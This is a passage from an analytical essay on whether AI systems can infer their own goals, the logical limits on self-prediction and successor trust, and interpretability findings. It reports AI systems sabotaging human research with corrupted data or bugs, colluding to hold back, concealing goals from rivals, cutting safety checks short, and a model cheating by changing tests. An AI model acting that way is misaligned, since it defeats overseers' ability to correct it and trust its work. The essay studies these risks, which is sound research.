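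Ruthenis relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world contains categories that very different learners would all arrive at. If each habit is built around one of these categories, the habit should have a compact description. The hypothesis is plausible for chess, which has written rules and an official result, but less obvious for a habit such as being tactful.

The model also treats every habit as having a goal. Ruthenis hesitates over a habit of folding blankets, which looks like a mere skill, but decides to count it as a very weak value, on the grounds that a planner trying to find out what it was made for should consider every clue. This makes every subsystem a sub-agent by definition, so a planner that followed the rule could never discover that one of its parts is only a subsystem.

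*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022) raises a further doubt with a similar theory about people. It suggests that people look at their past behaviour, ask what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve, and then adopt the answer as a goal. The goal may have been a fiction until they adopted it. For example, infants pay special attention to snakes. An older child might take this interest as a sign that snakes are dangerous and become afraid of them. But the child could equally conclude that snakes are good to eat, and tsvibt leaves open why a child would settle on one interpretation over the other.

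The chess habit has the same problem. Its record fits "win at chess", "win at whatever game is in progress" and "beat this class of opponent". The planner can rule out some of these by simulating cases, but only if it thinks to test them. Once the planner adopts one and acts on it, that description becomes accurate even if it wasn't before. An observer would therefore need data from before the system reached its conclusion to tell whether it had discovered its motive or invented it.

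tsvibt admits that the theory is hard to test on people too. Those who agree to display a small sign are later more willing to put up a large, ugly one with a similar message, as if they had concluded that the cause mattered to them. Yet people sometimes treat a past good deed as permission to do the opposite.

### Whether the planner could read them

One commenter doubted that habits would be as opaque as the model requires. A network that learns to predict its own future states would also learn to predict its habits. It could predict, for example, that it would stare at the doughnuts even when it planned to leave the shop. Habits would also share machinery, such as a single calculation of whether the far side of the room is within reach. Ruthenis replied that predicting a habit from its past behaviour is different from finding a place in the habit where its purpose is written. Shared formats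 for inputs and outputs don't provide such a place. Both can be right, in which case the planner would still have to infer its habits' goals, but would already have practice predicting what those habits do.

The same commenter pointed out that people often can't say why they think someone is angry with them. That is a belief about the world, so the world model may be no more readable than the habits. According to Ruthenis, imagining a scene sets off the relevant habits, and their effects feed into the prediction without explanation. Ruthenis therefore counts only the part that is consistently formatted and open to conscious access as the world model, and concedes that this is somewhat circular. This definition guarantees that the planner can read the world model, but it leaves open how much of a real network's knowledge is stored there. Language models report unreliably on injected concepts,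 which is a reason not to assume that most of their knowledge is.

Another commenter asked why training would push the planner to write the goals down. If the habits already direct it well in every situation in training, there are no errors left to correct. Ruthenis accepted this for training in a single setting. A person who has lived in only one society can follow its norms without asking what they are for, but someone who keeps moving between societies does better to work out that the norms are meant to make people happy, and to find out what makes people happy in each new place. The argument that a planner would work out its own motives therefore applies only to systems whose training is varied enough that fixed habits keep failing.

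### Whether merging pays

The sharpest disagreement was over the claim that "everything wants to be a wrapper-mind" in the limit. The first commenter saw values as a standard for making trade-offs, say between chances to eat ice cream and chances to make diamonds. A system can use such a standard without trying to maximise some total everywhere. The commenter was also suspicious of a planner that minimises the distance to a target. Someone who wants ice cream within three hours doesn't spend all her money hiring friends to buy it from different shops, even though this would make success more certain.

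Ruthenis answered that ice cream and diamonds would stay separate goals with an exchange rate between them, and that how much effort to spend on planning is part of the problem the planner receives. Ruthenis also changed the argument for merging. The revised claim is that training would build in the drive to merge, not that a collection of habits would seek to merge. The reason given is that a system that pursued the reward single-mindedly could construct whatever habits it needed in any new setting. But this shows only that such a system would score well. A key point of the original argument was that training can't jump to a design just because it would score well, so the revised argument still depends on a route by small steps.

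The model borrows many of its examples from people, so evidence about people is relevant. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, find little evidence that violating rules of consistency harms people, and argue that behaviour that works well can be incoherent. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest that people have no universal scale of value. If that is also true of a trained system, the sum of its activation strengths may not measure anything. The strengths of 10 and 500 in the chess example determine which habit acts first, but they don't show that a message matters fifty times as much as a game.

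The planner might also act to stop its goals from being merged. The second commenter imagined one run of the planner, while trying to win a chess game, noticing that another run was about to replace the goal of chess wins with league points, and acting to prevent it. Ruthenis thought most runs would be too narrow for this, just as someone escaping certain death doesn't stop to consider what her moral philosophy might later do to her survival instinct. The commenter replied that runs with long-term goals would then gradually eliminate the others. Ruthenis answered that a system without quick, short-sighted habits wouldn't last long in a fight, and that a strong preference for enjoying things might protect a weak preference for crisps.

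Ruthenis agreed that resistance happens in people. Some distrust arguments for the greater good and keep to rules such as "don't kill", even when they understand what the rules are for. A habit that can block certain lines of thought has an advantage over one that can't, and it could stop the merging at any point. A planner might therefore understand its goals, list them and leave them separate.

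Even a planner willing to examine its motives could reach different conclusions about them depending on its experiences. Ruthenis describes someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but would flee from a real one. In a country with few spiders, she concludes that she likes spiders. After moving somewhere with many, she either decides that she likes them only from a distance or suppresses the fear. If she had experienced all three reactions equally often from the start, she might have settled on mild interest mixed with dread. A model with frozen weights may be less prone to this, because its conclusions don't become new habits and it can re-examine its original motives. It still has no known correct answers to check whether it identified those motives correctly. Ruthenis lists several claims that still need proof, including that heuristics are a meaningful unit and that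 nothing pushes them to become readable.

### A program with its own complete text

Even if all the premises hold and the planner is very good at studying itself, there are mathematical limits on what it could find out. Ruthenis touches on one possible limit. A planner can only learn what it is currently thinking by starting another process to summarise its thoughts. That process needs another to summarise it, so the last one always goes unobserved. This might suggest that no system can hold a complete description of itself.

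For a program's text, that conclusion is false. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can always obtain its own full description. By his recursion theorem, for any program Q that takes a text and an input, there is a program P such that, for every input x,

P(x) = Q(text of P, x).

Q can be anything, such as a program that counts the letters in the text or one that simulates it. The construction avoids the regress by using one piece of text twice, as an instruction to follow and as material to copy. An English sentence can do the same:

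Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this sentence prints exactly this sentence.

A neural network with access to its own weight file doesn't need the trick. If it has 100 billion weights stored in two bytes each, the file takes up 200 gigabytes, which the system would have to read in pieces. The file contains every weight but no explanation of what the weights do, so the chess habit is somewhere in it, unlabeled.

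### No general test of behaviour

The next step would be to work out from the text what the program will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a chess program will ever resign. For any program P, someone could write a chess program that first runs P in a sealed simulation, discards the result and then resigns. This chess program resigns if P finishes and never resigns if P runs for ever. A checker that could always predict resignation could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

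Rice's theorem is about procedures that have to work for every program, so a particular program may still be analysable. For example, a program whose only instruction is "resign" is easy to predict. The theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether the chess habit will play to win in every position, but not to questions about how a program is built, such as how many attention heads a network has.

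The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and time. A network of fixed size always finishes a single pass, so in principle someone could check its response to every possible input. This is infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^4699 different prompts of 1,000 fragments. A model that runs in a loop and keeps adding to its own notes is closer to the situation Rice described.

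### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A different argument applies even to small, finite systems. Suppose a system has to open a chess game by moving either the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. It has a forecasting procedure, which by Kleene's theorem it can run on its own text. It reads the forecast and plays the other move, so any forecast is wrong. If the procedure never gives an answer, the system never moves, and the procedure has failed to produce a forecast at all. No procedure, however clever, can correctly forecast the move of a system that uses it this way.

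Giving odds instead of a definite answer doesn't help. If the system moves the queen's pawn whenever the forecast gives the king's pawn a probability of at least ½, and moves the king's pawn otherwise, the forecast never gives the actual move a probability above ½. A deadline doesn't help either. If the system has ten seconds to move and the forecast takes nine, it has one second left to do the opposite.

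The argument depends on the system seeing the forecast before it acts. An observer with a faster computer could run a copy of the whole system, forecasting procedure included, and predict the move perfectly as long as she kept the answer to herself. So there can be a fact about what a system will do that others can know in advance and the system can't. (Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, causes separate trouble for a system that wants to trust its successor.)

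The system also has to react sharply to the forecast. Suppose that it chooses partly at random, and that forecasting a king's pawn move with probability q makes it play that move with probability 0.9 − 0.6q. A higher forecast still makes the move less likely, but a forecast of 56.25% is correct, because 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. Whenever the probability of the move changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct, because as q goes from 0 to 1 the graph of that probability has to meet the line where the two are equal.

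### Modelling one part at a time

A planner studying its chess habit needs much less than complete, guaranteed self-prediction. That would require a method that covers every behaviour in every situation, including those in which the system reads the prediction and reacts to it. Rice's theorem rules out a general method, and the contrary chess player shows that in some of these situations there is no correct prediction for the system to find.

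In the model that Ruthenis describes, the habit's only input is the board, so it can't react to the planner's forecast and make it wrong. The habit is also only part of the system, so the planner can run it on an imagined position without simulating its own planning as well. For a single position, this gives the habit's exact move.

A general description such as "plays to win" can't be certain in this way, but the planner can test it. Suppose it draws 300 positions at random from its past games and the habit behaves as described in all of them. If the description were wrong for 1% of such positions, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the planner can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%. It has learned nothing about positions unlike those in its past games, and it would have to repeat the test if further training changed the habit.

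A planner's predictions about itself are least reliable for parts that respond to its own thoughts. Ruthenis gives the example of a fear that makes someone flinch away from any plan involving what she fears. Such a part could interfere with the planner's attempt to study it, and predicting its behavior could change that behavior.

A planner can also make a description of its own decisions false by reading it. If it learns that its habit in chess is to play on too long in lost positions, it may start overruling the habit and resigning earlier. The description "this system plays on in lost positions" was correct when the planner wrote it but would then be false. A description of the habit's output, before the planner decides whether to follow it, would remain true.

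## Whether an AI could trust a successor it designed

An AI system that builds a successor can avoid self-defeating forecasts by keeping its predictions from the successor. But if the successor is more capable than its designer, the designer may not be able to make many detailed predictions. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the principle that a designer able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The designer therefore has to rely on general facts, such as a guarantee that the successor never acts without first proving the action safe.

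Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to develop such a guarantee in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor of the same kind, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles laid across a floor.

### The step that the designer can't prove

The agents in this model act only on proof. Each has a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Suppose the designer wants to build a successor with the same theory and the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can prove:

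If the successor does a, then T proves that a is safe.

What it needs to prove is that if the successor does a, then a is safe. The missing step is:

If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

This looks harmless, since the designer already acts on proofs in T. But it has to prove the step inside T, for proofs that it hasn't seen. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a theory can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. His argument uses three properties of T:

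- If T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves the statement.
- T proves that if it proves both A and "if A then B", it proves B.
- T proves that it has the first property.

A trick like Kleene's also lets T contain a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ."

1. Suppose T proves L. By the first property, T also proves "T proves L". Since L is the statement "if T proves L, then φ", T proves φ.
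2. The other two properties let T carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining this to the previous line, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That statement is L, so T proves L.
5. By the first property, T proves "T proves L". Together with step 3, this gives a proof of φ.

Since φ can be any statement, a designer that could prove the missing step for every action could also prove that pouring petrol on the fire is safe. If its theory could prove the step for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1 and contradict itself. So a consistent theory can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

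The designer can't find the proof that its own rule requires, but that doesn't suggest the successor is dangerous. The designer could check each of the successor's proofs as they came in, although the successor could then act no faster than the designer could check them.

### Ways round the obstacle

The designer could give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, define T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, but after three successions the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because every descending sequence of these levels is finite.

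Each step down to a weaker theory also means the successor can prove less mathematics than its designer. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, can prove for any particular height that every strategy eventually kills a hydra of that height. Proving this for all heights at once requires something more, such as an added axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. A designer with that axiom could prove the general result, but a successor limited to Peano arithmetic could not.

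Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the problem. One uses an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory justifies trust in the next one but not in itself. A condition on every step prevents an agent using the first theory from treating the whole sequence as a single theory, which would bring the contradiction back. But the first theory proves that standard set theory is contradictory, which mathematicians believe is false. The other method introduces an unspecified whole number k. As long as k is above zero, the agent may rely on its theory's proofs, but it must replace k with k − 1 in the conclusions. From outside the theory, k can be as large as anyone likes, and so can the number of successors. But it isn't clear what k would mean to an agent that used the theory.

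Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief share the three properties above and become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences, and it offers two replacements. Any logic that keeps such sentences and avoids Löb's theorem has to weaken at least one of the properties, for example by dropping the rule that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds a notion of "assertible" statements that obeys weaker rules than truth does.

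Löb's theorem is about proof, so it may not limit an agent that works with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. The probabilities act as prices, and no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited sum. Roughly, this implies that when the program assumes it will later give a statement a probability above 0.7, it gives the statement at least 0.7 under that assumption. But this holds only in the limit, and the program is far too slow to use. The result also covers only the program's trust in its own later probabilities, and a redesigned successor might calculate differently.

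In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results in which agents that choose actions by expected utility have, under certain conditions, no reason to change how they make decisions. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem assumes that an agent has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs and makes no mistake about which later choice will be best. If the agent can misjudge that choice by up to ε, a self-modification might look better by up to ε. More seriously, an agent that has already worked out every consequence can't have a successor that reasons better than it does, so the theorem leaves out the case that made trust difficult.

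Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but consider such proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. A neural network could therefore still build another one despite the theorem, but it could not be completely certain about its successor merely because the two reason in the same way.

### What explicit parts would change

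Weaver also suggests letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its own source code. For example, a successor might take over the thinking while the original machine keeps control of the actions. An explicit agent structure would make such limits easier to set.

Suppose an AI system that runs a warehouse designs a successor in three parts. A world model predicts the results of possible plans, a goal component scores the results, and a selector carries out the plan with the highest score. The goal component is a single line:

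score = parcels delivered intact − 1,000 × people injured.

The designer can confirm that this is the line it intended, that the selector always picks the highest score, and that no other code can move a robot or edit the line. These checks cover even plans that the designer could never have thought of. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such checks, because the designer can choose code simple enough to analyse. Löb's theorem doesn't rule them out either, because the designer is proving a fact about how the selector works, not that all the successor's conclusions are true. The designer can leave billions of weights in the world model unexamined and test the model's predictions against what happens.

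The goal component receives only a number from the world model, which determines what counts as a person. If everyone in the training images wore a yellow vest, the world model might count only people in yellow vests. A plan that runs over a visitor in a suit would then lose no points, even though the successor had passed every check.

Freezing the old concept of a person would preserve its mistakes and prevent the successor from learning a better one. The designer could instead show the old and new world models the same scenes and compare their counts, but only for scenes the old model can handle. To check the interface properly, the designer has to understand how the world model produces those two numbers, which is a smaller task than understanding the whole network but of the same kind.

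Protecting the goal is not enough either. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: what it can represent, how it learns, how it decides which changes to accept, its memory, and its interface to reward or utility. Changing any of the first three can make later correction less effective even while short-term performance stays high. For example, the warehouse system might keep its score line intact but stop learning from accident reports.

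Restoring an explicit part may not undo the effects of having changed it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) considers an agent that reads a file describing its character before every interaction. The paper observes that restoring an earlier version of the file doesn't erase the memories the agent formed under the changed version. The file is easy to read and adjust, but it can't be tuned separately if its effects have spread to parts the designer can't read.

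### Why an AI might decline to build a successor

Engineers build bridges without first proving that arithmetic is consistent, and an AI system might likewise build a successor without such a proof. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Salib, a law professor, applies the argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would threaten people to an AI considering building a better one. When he writes that an AI would "fear" this, he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it did.

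His example is an AI trained to make paper clips. If it builds a better version and rewards that version for its own output, the two will compete for metal. Both versions could instead receive their reward from the same function, running on the same hardware, but this still fails if the first AI never cared about the reward. It may have learned to value bending metal, because bending earned the reward in training. If the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value that, it will make more clips but, by the first AI's values, waste metal.

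Salib cites a real experiment in which training produced a similar mistake. Researchers rewarded a program for opening chests in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. Opening a chest used up a key. When the researchers then gave the program twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

To pass on its values, the AI would have to find its goals among billions of weights, which people also find hard. Exact copies would need no retraining, but an AI that wants to do a task itself, such as bending metal, would compete with its copies. The AI could instead change gradually and go back if its goals start to drift. Salib replies that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. The AI would therefore have to stop just before the change, and it probably couldn't identify that moment unless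 it could read its own weights.

Explicit goals would weaken this argument, and Salib limits his claim about hidden goals to current methods of machine learning. A system with a written goal component could copy it exactly, so the designer's remaining worry would be the world model. But a neural network would first have to write that component by inferring its goals from its habits, like Ruthenis's planner, and the successor would inherit any error. Explicit goals also wouldn't end the rivalry between copies. The AI could avoid this by changing "clips I make" to "clips anyone makes", but that is a different goal.

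Whether an AI holds back also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor (giving it the intended goals). Salib expects a pause in the three orders where it recognises the danger before it can align a successor. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument, while few can advance AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AI systems wouldn't need to pause, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

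AI systems may not get to decide whether their successors are built. They already do part of the work of AI development, but people direct it, and Salib warns that people could use systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI. His argument also assumes that a system cares what happens after its successor takes over. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if the next model has different goals.

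An experimenter could test the incentive by training a known goal into a model and letting it approve or refuse its own retraining. The model would be able to inspect the retrained version's goals first in only some trials. If Salib is right, the model should approve more often when it can inspect those goals and finds them unchanged. Salib reports that models such as GPT-4 can explain the risk that one AI poses to another, but such explanations are a poor substitute for this test because they may only repeat an argument from the training text.

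### Whether small steps are enough

Clymer, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, argues that no AI system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. He was responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, not to Salib, but if he is right, Salib's pause could be short. Each generation would build a slightly more capable successor, and as the systems improved, they could put more work into checking the next one. An AI might also interpret its successor more easily than a person could, because the two might "think" in the same language, though the evidence on whether similar models explain each other better is mixed.

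Clymer suggests two ways a weaker system could check a stronger one's work. In Clymer's example, a system that can do research tasks that take a human expert 12 months is training a successor to do 24-month tasks. It could run many copies of itself to evaluate a single 24-month project. Or it could set problems it couldn't solve but has the answers to, such as forecasting events that have already happened, and hide the answers from the successor.

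Clymer asks only that the first system reliably follow instructions on research tasks, so that people can have it build a system that follows instructions more widely. Commenters objected that the plan assumes much of what it is supposed to achieve. One noted that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where an automatic check can at least catch it changing the tests. It is much harder to check whether a piece of alignment research will make the next system more obedient or better at avoiding oversight. Clymer agreed that people have to align some system themselves, but argued that this system needn't be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate.

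Small steps help only if the errors don't build up. Suppose every generation adds 1 unit of drift to the goals, and checking leaves a fraction r of the drift from earlier generations:

dₙ₊₁ = r × dₙ + 1.

Starting from zero, the drift never exceeds 2 units if r is ½. After 20 generations, it reaches 20 units if r is 1 and about 57 if r is 1.1. Clymer's hope that partly aligned systems will build better aligned ones amounts to hoping that r is below 1. But a system that compares its successor only with itself can't remove the drift it inherited, because it treats that drift as part of its own goal. It needs a fixed reference, such as instructions from people or a written goal component. A written goal helps only while each generation understands its words in the same way.

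Researchers could measure this in small models by training a known goal into the first model, letting each generation train the next, and testing for the goal after one, five and twenty generations. Testing only the first successor wouldn't be enough. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a similar point about performance by constructing two lines of self-modifying agents. In both lines, the first agent can do one task out of four and the second can do two. Every test at the first step gives identical results for both lines, but a later agent in one line learns a third task, while the other line never improves again. The proof allows a modification to change the agent in any way, so early tests could be more informative if there were limits on what a successor may change.

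Wang, Piękos and colleagues report a related mismatch in practice in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Among coding agents that edit their own code, the ones with the best benchmark scores do not necessarily have the most potential for further improvement.

### Checking against the clock

An AI that could check its successor properly might not have time to do so. In a story from *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, a paper-clip AI devises an excellent two-day check, which involves running the successor in simulated environments and inspecting its circuits as it thinks. It then discovers a rival with 1,193 copies, several of which are experimenting with new versions of themselves and don't much care whether those versions share their goals. Many of the new versions don't work, but some do. The paper-clip AI calculates that it will fall permanently behind unless it releases its successor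 within two hours, so it cuts the check short.

Testing each successor too briefly can leave a large risk of losing the goal over many successions. Suppose the method runs 100 independent tests an hour and the successor passes them all. After two days, or 4,800 tests, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.06%. After two hours, or 200 tests, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. If the chance of losing the goal at each succession equaled these upper limits, the goal would have a 94% chance of surviving 100 successions with two days of testing each, and a 22% chance with two hours each.

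One commenter proposed not building messy models if they are too hard to align. The post's author replied that successors can be interpretable to different degrees, and that insisting on very interpretable ones is a kind of tax, which might never fall to zero. Another commenter expected the tax to shrink or even become a benefit, because networks with fewer connections can be faster and easier to verify. Developers can measure the tax by building explicit and ordinary systems for the same work and comparing their cost and performance. They can also record whether they spend less time on checks when a competitor is about to release a system. Neither measurement would show how a race between far more capable systems would go.

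Salib thinks AI systems might avoid such a race. The first one able to improve itself would have no rivals of its kind, and a few later ones could agree to hold back. They might reveal their code to one another, or recognise that they are exact copies and so likely to make the same choice. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. But he acknowledges that revealing code helps only if the other side can understand it. An AI that couldn't read its successor's goals probably couldn't read a rival's either. A rival could also show it a harmless goal component while hiding how its world model defines the words in that component.

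## What internal parts have been found in trained models

An AI system can read its own motives, or write them into a successor, only if training has given it parts that amount to motives. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that learning from reward produces many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active mainly in situations like those that formed it. A toddler who has often enjoyed juice acquires a shard that draws her to a juice carton she can see but doesn't affect whether she shares a toy. The theory was about people, but Pope and Turner expected something similar in artificial networks. The chess and message habits in Ruthenis's model closely resemble shards.

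### Cheese, corners and planned routes

Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for such influences in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a small network that guides a mouse through mazes, which other researchers had trained with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It is more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese is close to the point where the two routes divide.

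Eleven channels in the network, each a grid of activations laid over the maze, track where the cheese is. When the researchers wrote a false position into these channels, the mouse often went there, although their control was partial. They also recorded activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracting the difference made the mouse behave much as if there were no cheese.

The mouse's behaviour could come from two influences triggered by different situations, or from a single rule that weighs distance against position. The eleven channels encode only the cheese's location. They are a subsystem that a cheese-seeking part could use.

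Researchers took up the technique more widely than the theory. Later in 2023, Turner and others steered a language model with the difference v between its activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". While the model wrote, they added this pattern to its activations h, with a strength α of their choosing:

h → h + αv.

Researchers have found plans in other game-playing networks. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure. They could read from its activations, for each square, the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which the player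 would push a box off it. Altering the network's representations of these directions changed the player's route.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Certain weights extend a tentative path square by square, forwards and backwards. When paths compete, the network keeps the one with the stronger activations. It handles each box separately.

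These parts have clear functions, and changing them has roughly the effect expected from their descriptions. Ruthenis also assumed that habits compete by activation strength, but in Sokoban the competitors are routes, all aimed at solving the level. A network can therefore contain a planner with many candidate plans without containing parts that pursue different goals.

### Directions for character traits

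In language models, the nearest thing to a motive that researchers can adjust is a direction for a character trait. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found such directions for traits including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They prompted a model to show the trait, prompted it again to avoid the trait, and calculated

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

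Adding v made the model more sycophantic. Movement along v during fine-tuning also tracked how much of the trait the model acquired.

This gives engineers a usable control, but it is weak evidence that the model has a separate part for the trait. The subtraction produces a direction for any trait a researcher can describe, whether or not such a part exists. Directions can also overlap, so an engineer who reduces sycophancy might change warmth as well. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first raises the reading along the second by 3.

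An active direction also doesn't have to describe the model itself. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the AI assistant. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that models represent their default assistant character with much the same machinery as other characters. The main dimension along which the characters differ is how closely they resemble the assistant, so they look more like points on a scale than separate entities.

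### Voices in a chain of reasoning

A model may still draw on several characters to produce one answer. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers strengthen this habit by rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these chains work partly because they imitate conversation between people with different outlooks.

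Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and several ordinary chat models worked through 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted conversational behaviours in the reasoning. The table compares each reasoning model with a chat model built on the same base. It shows how much more often the reasoning model produced each behaviour, in percentage points, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the reasoning.

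| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The judging model also divided each reasoning chain into voices. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge counted seven voices. One proposed bold alternatives, and another objected that "deep-seated" added an idea that wasn't in the original. In the corresponding chat model's reasoning, the judge found only one voice, a generalist.

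To test whether the conversational style affects accuracy, Kim and colleagues changed the activations of a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a set of 32,768. One direction is active at words that express surprise, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1% of them. Adding the surprise direction raised the score to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered the score to 23.8%.

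The extra surprise also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for 0.066 of a total effect of 0.294, or about 22%. The rest might come from a wider range of voices or from something unmeasured. Steering with a random conversational direction also helped, but by only about 4 percentage points more than a random non-conversational one.

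The experiment has a weakness as evidence of separate parts, because a single adjustment increased questions, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations together. It also activated hundreds more of the directions associated with personality and expertise. For a sceptic to be separately tunable, an adjustment would have to reduce objections without changing the flow of suggestions.

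Kim and colleagues also watched conversational habits develop during training. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for solving the puzzles and formatting its answers correctly. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts between approaches became more common, though the training didn't directly reward them. Reconciliation hardly increased, which suggests that the approaches competed more than they combined. By step 120, the model's text had begun to use "we", and the judge distinguished two personas in it, a methodical solver and a more exploratory one.

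In a further experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned models on worked solutions written as either a dialogue or a monologue, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model that started with dialogues scored about 38%, compared with 28% for the one that started with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. However, the Qwen model without preliminary fine-tuning eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. The dialogue format evidently helps models learn this task, but it could help even if the model has no separate machinery for each speaker, because a written objection gives the model something to answer regardless of what produced it.

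Kim and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of real debates with the names removed. It assigned words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but it would presumably also find five speakers in a five-character play by one author. The voices in the reasoning might still share all their circuits, and the sceptic and the enthusiast might both pursue only the correct answer.

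The activation data don't settle this either. Steering activated more directions that a language model had labelled as personality-related, such as one for informal expressions of confusion or frustration. But such a direction can respond to frustrated wording even if the model has no frustrated part.

Kim and colleagues examined two large reasoning models and take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or a single mind simulating one. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further on the same evidence, describing a "society of thought debating inside every reasoning model". Evans and Agüera y Arcas also took part in the study by Kim and colleagues.

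### A shared workspace of words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for structure in how information moves through a model. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference between unconscious and conscious processing with the circuits that control breathing and a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models have a comparable division, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

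Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them. At each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the activations h would affect the activations at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying the activations by J and then applying the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging separates a general readiness to mention a concept from what the model is about to output in one particular text. Each word has its own direction, and the workspace consists of everything that can be expressed by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

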